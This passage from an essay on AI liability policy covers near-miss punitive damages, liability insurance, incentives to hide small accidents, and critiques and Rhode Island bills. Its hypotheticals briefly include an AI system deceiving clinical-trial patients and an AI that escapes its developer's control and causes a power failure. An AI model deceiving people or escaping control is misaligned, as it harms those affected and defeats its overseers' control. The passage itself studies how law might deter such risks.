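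Some near misses would also go unnoticed. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that when a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Gradual disempowerment may produce no near misses, because it comes from millions of lawful decisions and has no obvious small version that a court could punish.

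### When the award bankrupts the developer

A company that cannot afford a prepaid charge cannot launch its model, whereas near-miss damages let it launch and go bankrupt later, which brings back the judgment-proof problem on a smaller scale. The prospect of bankruptcy could even make the company more dangerous. Ramakrishnan describes how a developer waiting for a ruinous judgment might "gamble for resurrection", taking further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. For an AI company, that could mean racing even faster to build a more powerful model.

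Hanson and Weil would therefore both require liability insurance. Weil would require more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could launch a model only if it persuaded an insurer to sell it an affordable policy, or investors to provide enough capital to cover the risk itself. This would also restrain a developer that greatly overestimated its model's safety.

Insurance against near misses avoids the main problem with insurance against extinction, because the world would survive and the insurer would have to pay. The insurer would therefore have a reason to inspect the developer and charge for the risk. In the opening example, a fair premium for the $116 billion award would be $11.6 billion. The developer would pay it before anything went wrong, so fully insured near-miss damages are largely a prepaid charge set by an insurer. Weil calls this combination of damages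 and insurance a hybrid of liability and advance regulation.

But no insurer sells a policy anywhere near that size. Weil says in the AXRP interview that the largest policies tend to be around $10 billion. Even if the near miss were certain to happen, the award would be $11.6 billion, more than one of those policies could cover. Weil would start with a low estimate of what is insurable and let developers prove that they could buy more coverage. If a developer obtained a $100 billion policy, ordinary damages would cover harms up to that amount, and punitive damages would account only for the risk of larger harms.

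Insurers might also fail to judge how careful a developer is. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, draw this lesson from cyber insurance. Cyber insurers rely on questionnaires that miss important technical details, and they base most premiums on a customer's revenue or industry, so better security often doesn't lower the customer's premium. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 caught these insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have even less data, and to focus on limiting their customers' liability rather than making the systems safer, for instance by bringing in lawyers early.

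### Suppressing small accidents

Developers might learn to prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil's formula discourages this up to a point. Suppose *N* is $100 billion and a developer prevents half of its small accidents but leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged. *CT* falls by half, so each remaining plaintiff's punitive award doubles, and the developer still expects to pay $100 billion in total punitive damages.

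But if the developer prevents all the small accidents, it owes nothing. Suppose it could spend $1 billion either to prevent them or to halve the risk of catastrophe. Preventing the accidents would save it $100 billion in expected punitive damages, while halving the risk would save it $50 billion. The developer would therefore have more reason to prevent the small accidents, which serve as warnings, and leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged.

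Weil recognises this problem and uses the elasticities to limit it. Punitive damages should apply mainly when the company's cheapest way to prevent the accident would also reduce the larger risk. In the clinical trial, a company could stop the system from contacting patients, or find out why the system deceives people and correct the cause. Only the second remedy might do much to reduce the risk of extinction. If the first is much cheaper, the elasticity is low and the case should carry a smaller share of the punitive damages.

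This reply works only if some accidents are better guides to the larger risk than others, because the formula compares each accident's elasticity with the average. If every small accident had an elasticity of 0.05, every ratio would be 1, and the developer would owe the full $100 billion for accidents it could prevent without making extinction much less likely. Weil sees no strong reason to expect either a shortage of near misses or precautions that prevent only small accidents. That may be right for current systems, but larger awards give developers a stronger incentive to suppress small accidents.

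### Trout's objections

Trout, who instead proposes a government indemnity paid for in advance, objects that Weil's scheme is legally unprecedented, that suitable accidents may be hard to find, that courts would estimate the risks badly, and that companies would get only a vague signal about what to fix.

American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and constitutional due process limits how far these damages can exceed compensation. The punitive damages are 200 times the compensation in the clinical-trial example and 750 times in the $1.5 billion example. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would invite punitive damages under existing law if it released a dangerous model and argued that it could not have reduced the risk. But a court would still have to accept, without precedent, an award based on a catastrophe that never happened.

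Weil doesn't expect courts to make this change on their own. In the AXRP interview, Weil notes that courts have not followed an older proposal by the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who wanted punitive damages to make up for injurers who escape liability. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, and a clear statute might also answer part of the due process objection by giving companies fair notice.

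Trout's doubt about finding suitable accidents is hard to answer in advance. A court would need to know that a certain kind of deception or theft is associated with a greater risk of catastrophe, and there may be little evidence of this until a catastrophe has happened.

Trout expects courts to improvise their estimates, which would vary widely and miss much of the available information. Weil replies that juries need only be roughly right on average, since developers respond to the award they expect. Both sides would call experts, and the jury would know how the system had failed. Regulators would have to estimate the same risk earlier, with less information.

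When awards can bankrupt a company, large errors weaken deterrence even if the awards are correct on average. Suppose the correct award is $150 billion, and a jury is equally likely to award nothing or $300 billion. A developer with only $200 billion then expects to pay $100 billion rather than $150 billion.

Trout also suspects that companies would see good lawyers as a less risky investment than safety research. Spending $1 billion on legal work would save $10 billion if it cut a $100 billion award by 10%. But developers would probably also spend heavily to dispute a fee set in advance.

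### How central tort law should be

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think tort law should fill gaps in AI regulation and support it afterwards. If they had to choose between the two, they would probably choose regulation. They accept that courts can adapt to new technology case by case and may be harder for companies to influence than a single agency. But years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and most cases settle without creating a precedent. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms on grounds of fairness.

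In reply, Weil argues that liability should be the centrepiece of AI governance, with regulation and subsidies filling the gaps. Nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe, so regulators cannot write rules that would ensure its safety. Liability gives companies a reason to search for better methods instead of only complying with a rule. Weil agrees that courts may move too slowly and wants legislatures to set the liability rules in advance.

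Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, adds that liability can work even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is, because courts respond to injuries that have already happened. This advantage of ordinary damages doesn't extend to near-miss damages. A court can observe that 100 patients each lost $100,000, but it has to estimate the chance that the same system would have killed everyone.

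Ramakrishnan has since moved further from Weil. In 2024 he called tort law the best way to regulate AI, reasoning that highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now thinks they are appearing, and that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks before harm occurs, with independent parties checking that they do.

The two also disagree about negligence. Weil's July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, applies Weil's earlier argument against negligence law to harmful behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that drug companies breach their duty of care by selling a drug they know, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

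Ramakrishnan worries that strict liability would also make developers block useful features. A developer might stop its model from writing code that most users need because a few could misuse it. The developer would pay for the misuse but receive little of the benefit. Weil would subsidise beneficial AI separately, but Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about a particular feature. Near-miss damages could make this problem worse, because a feature that might lead to a $100 billion award would have to be very profitable to be worth offering.

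In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball argues for a narrower role for tort liability. He would let AI developers and their business customers divide most risks by contract, with AI systems negotiating the terms, and would protect participating developers from tort claims. The contracts could provide compensation for bystanders. Ball also considers compromises in which developers that met a regulator's standards or industry best practices would be largely safe from lawsuits.

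Ball says his contract system would probably not cover catastrophic risks, such as an accidental pandemic caused by a drug company's AI research. He thinks liability alone does little to prevent these either, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme harms. Near-miss damages might partly help, since managers may find it easier to imagine a lawsuit from 100 patients than the end of the world. But protecting developers from tort claims would also remove near-miss damages, and the public cannot negotiate a contract to replace them.

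### Bills that come closest

No American court or legislature appears to have adopted Hanson's or Weil's formula. The *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish Weil's proposal in 2027 under the title *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, according to Ramakrishnan's article.

Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that deals with the earlier step of making someone liable at all. It would apply when an AI system injured a bystander by doing something that would be a tort if a human did it. If the user and any company that had modified the system neither intended nor could reasonably have foreseen this conduct, the original developer would have to pay. A developer could defend itself by showing that the system met the standard of care for a human doing the same job, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly. A Senate committee recommended in March 2025 that the bill be held for further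 study (FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025)).

A later bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), contains the same defence. It adds another for a system that performs worse than its user expected but does nothing that would count as negligence or an intentional tort. Gilrein (2026), testifying for the industry group TechNet, opposed the bill, preferring a negligence standard and warning that strict liability would discourage developers from releasing open-source models.

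A rule like SB 358's could help bystanders in a case like Weil's clinical trial, because a human recruiter who deceived patients would also be liable. Compensating the 100 patients would cost the developer $10 million. Making the developer pay the other $2 billion in Weil's example would require a separate rule on punitive damages.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill would not apply to that accident, because 100 injured patients and $10 million of harm fall below its thresholds for catastrophic harm. It does allow a state's attorney general to seek civil penalties, normally capped at $5 million per violation but uncapped if the harm involves critical infrastructure. A court could perhaps use an uncapped penalty to charge for a near miss, such as a power failure caused by an AI system that had escaped its developer's control. But the bill contains no instruction to consider how much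 worse the accident could have been, so developers would have little reason to expect such a penalty.
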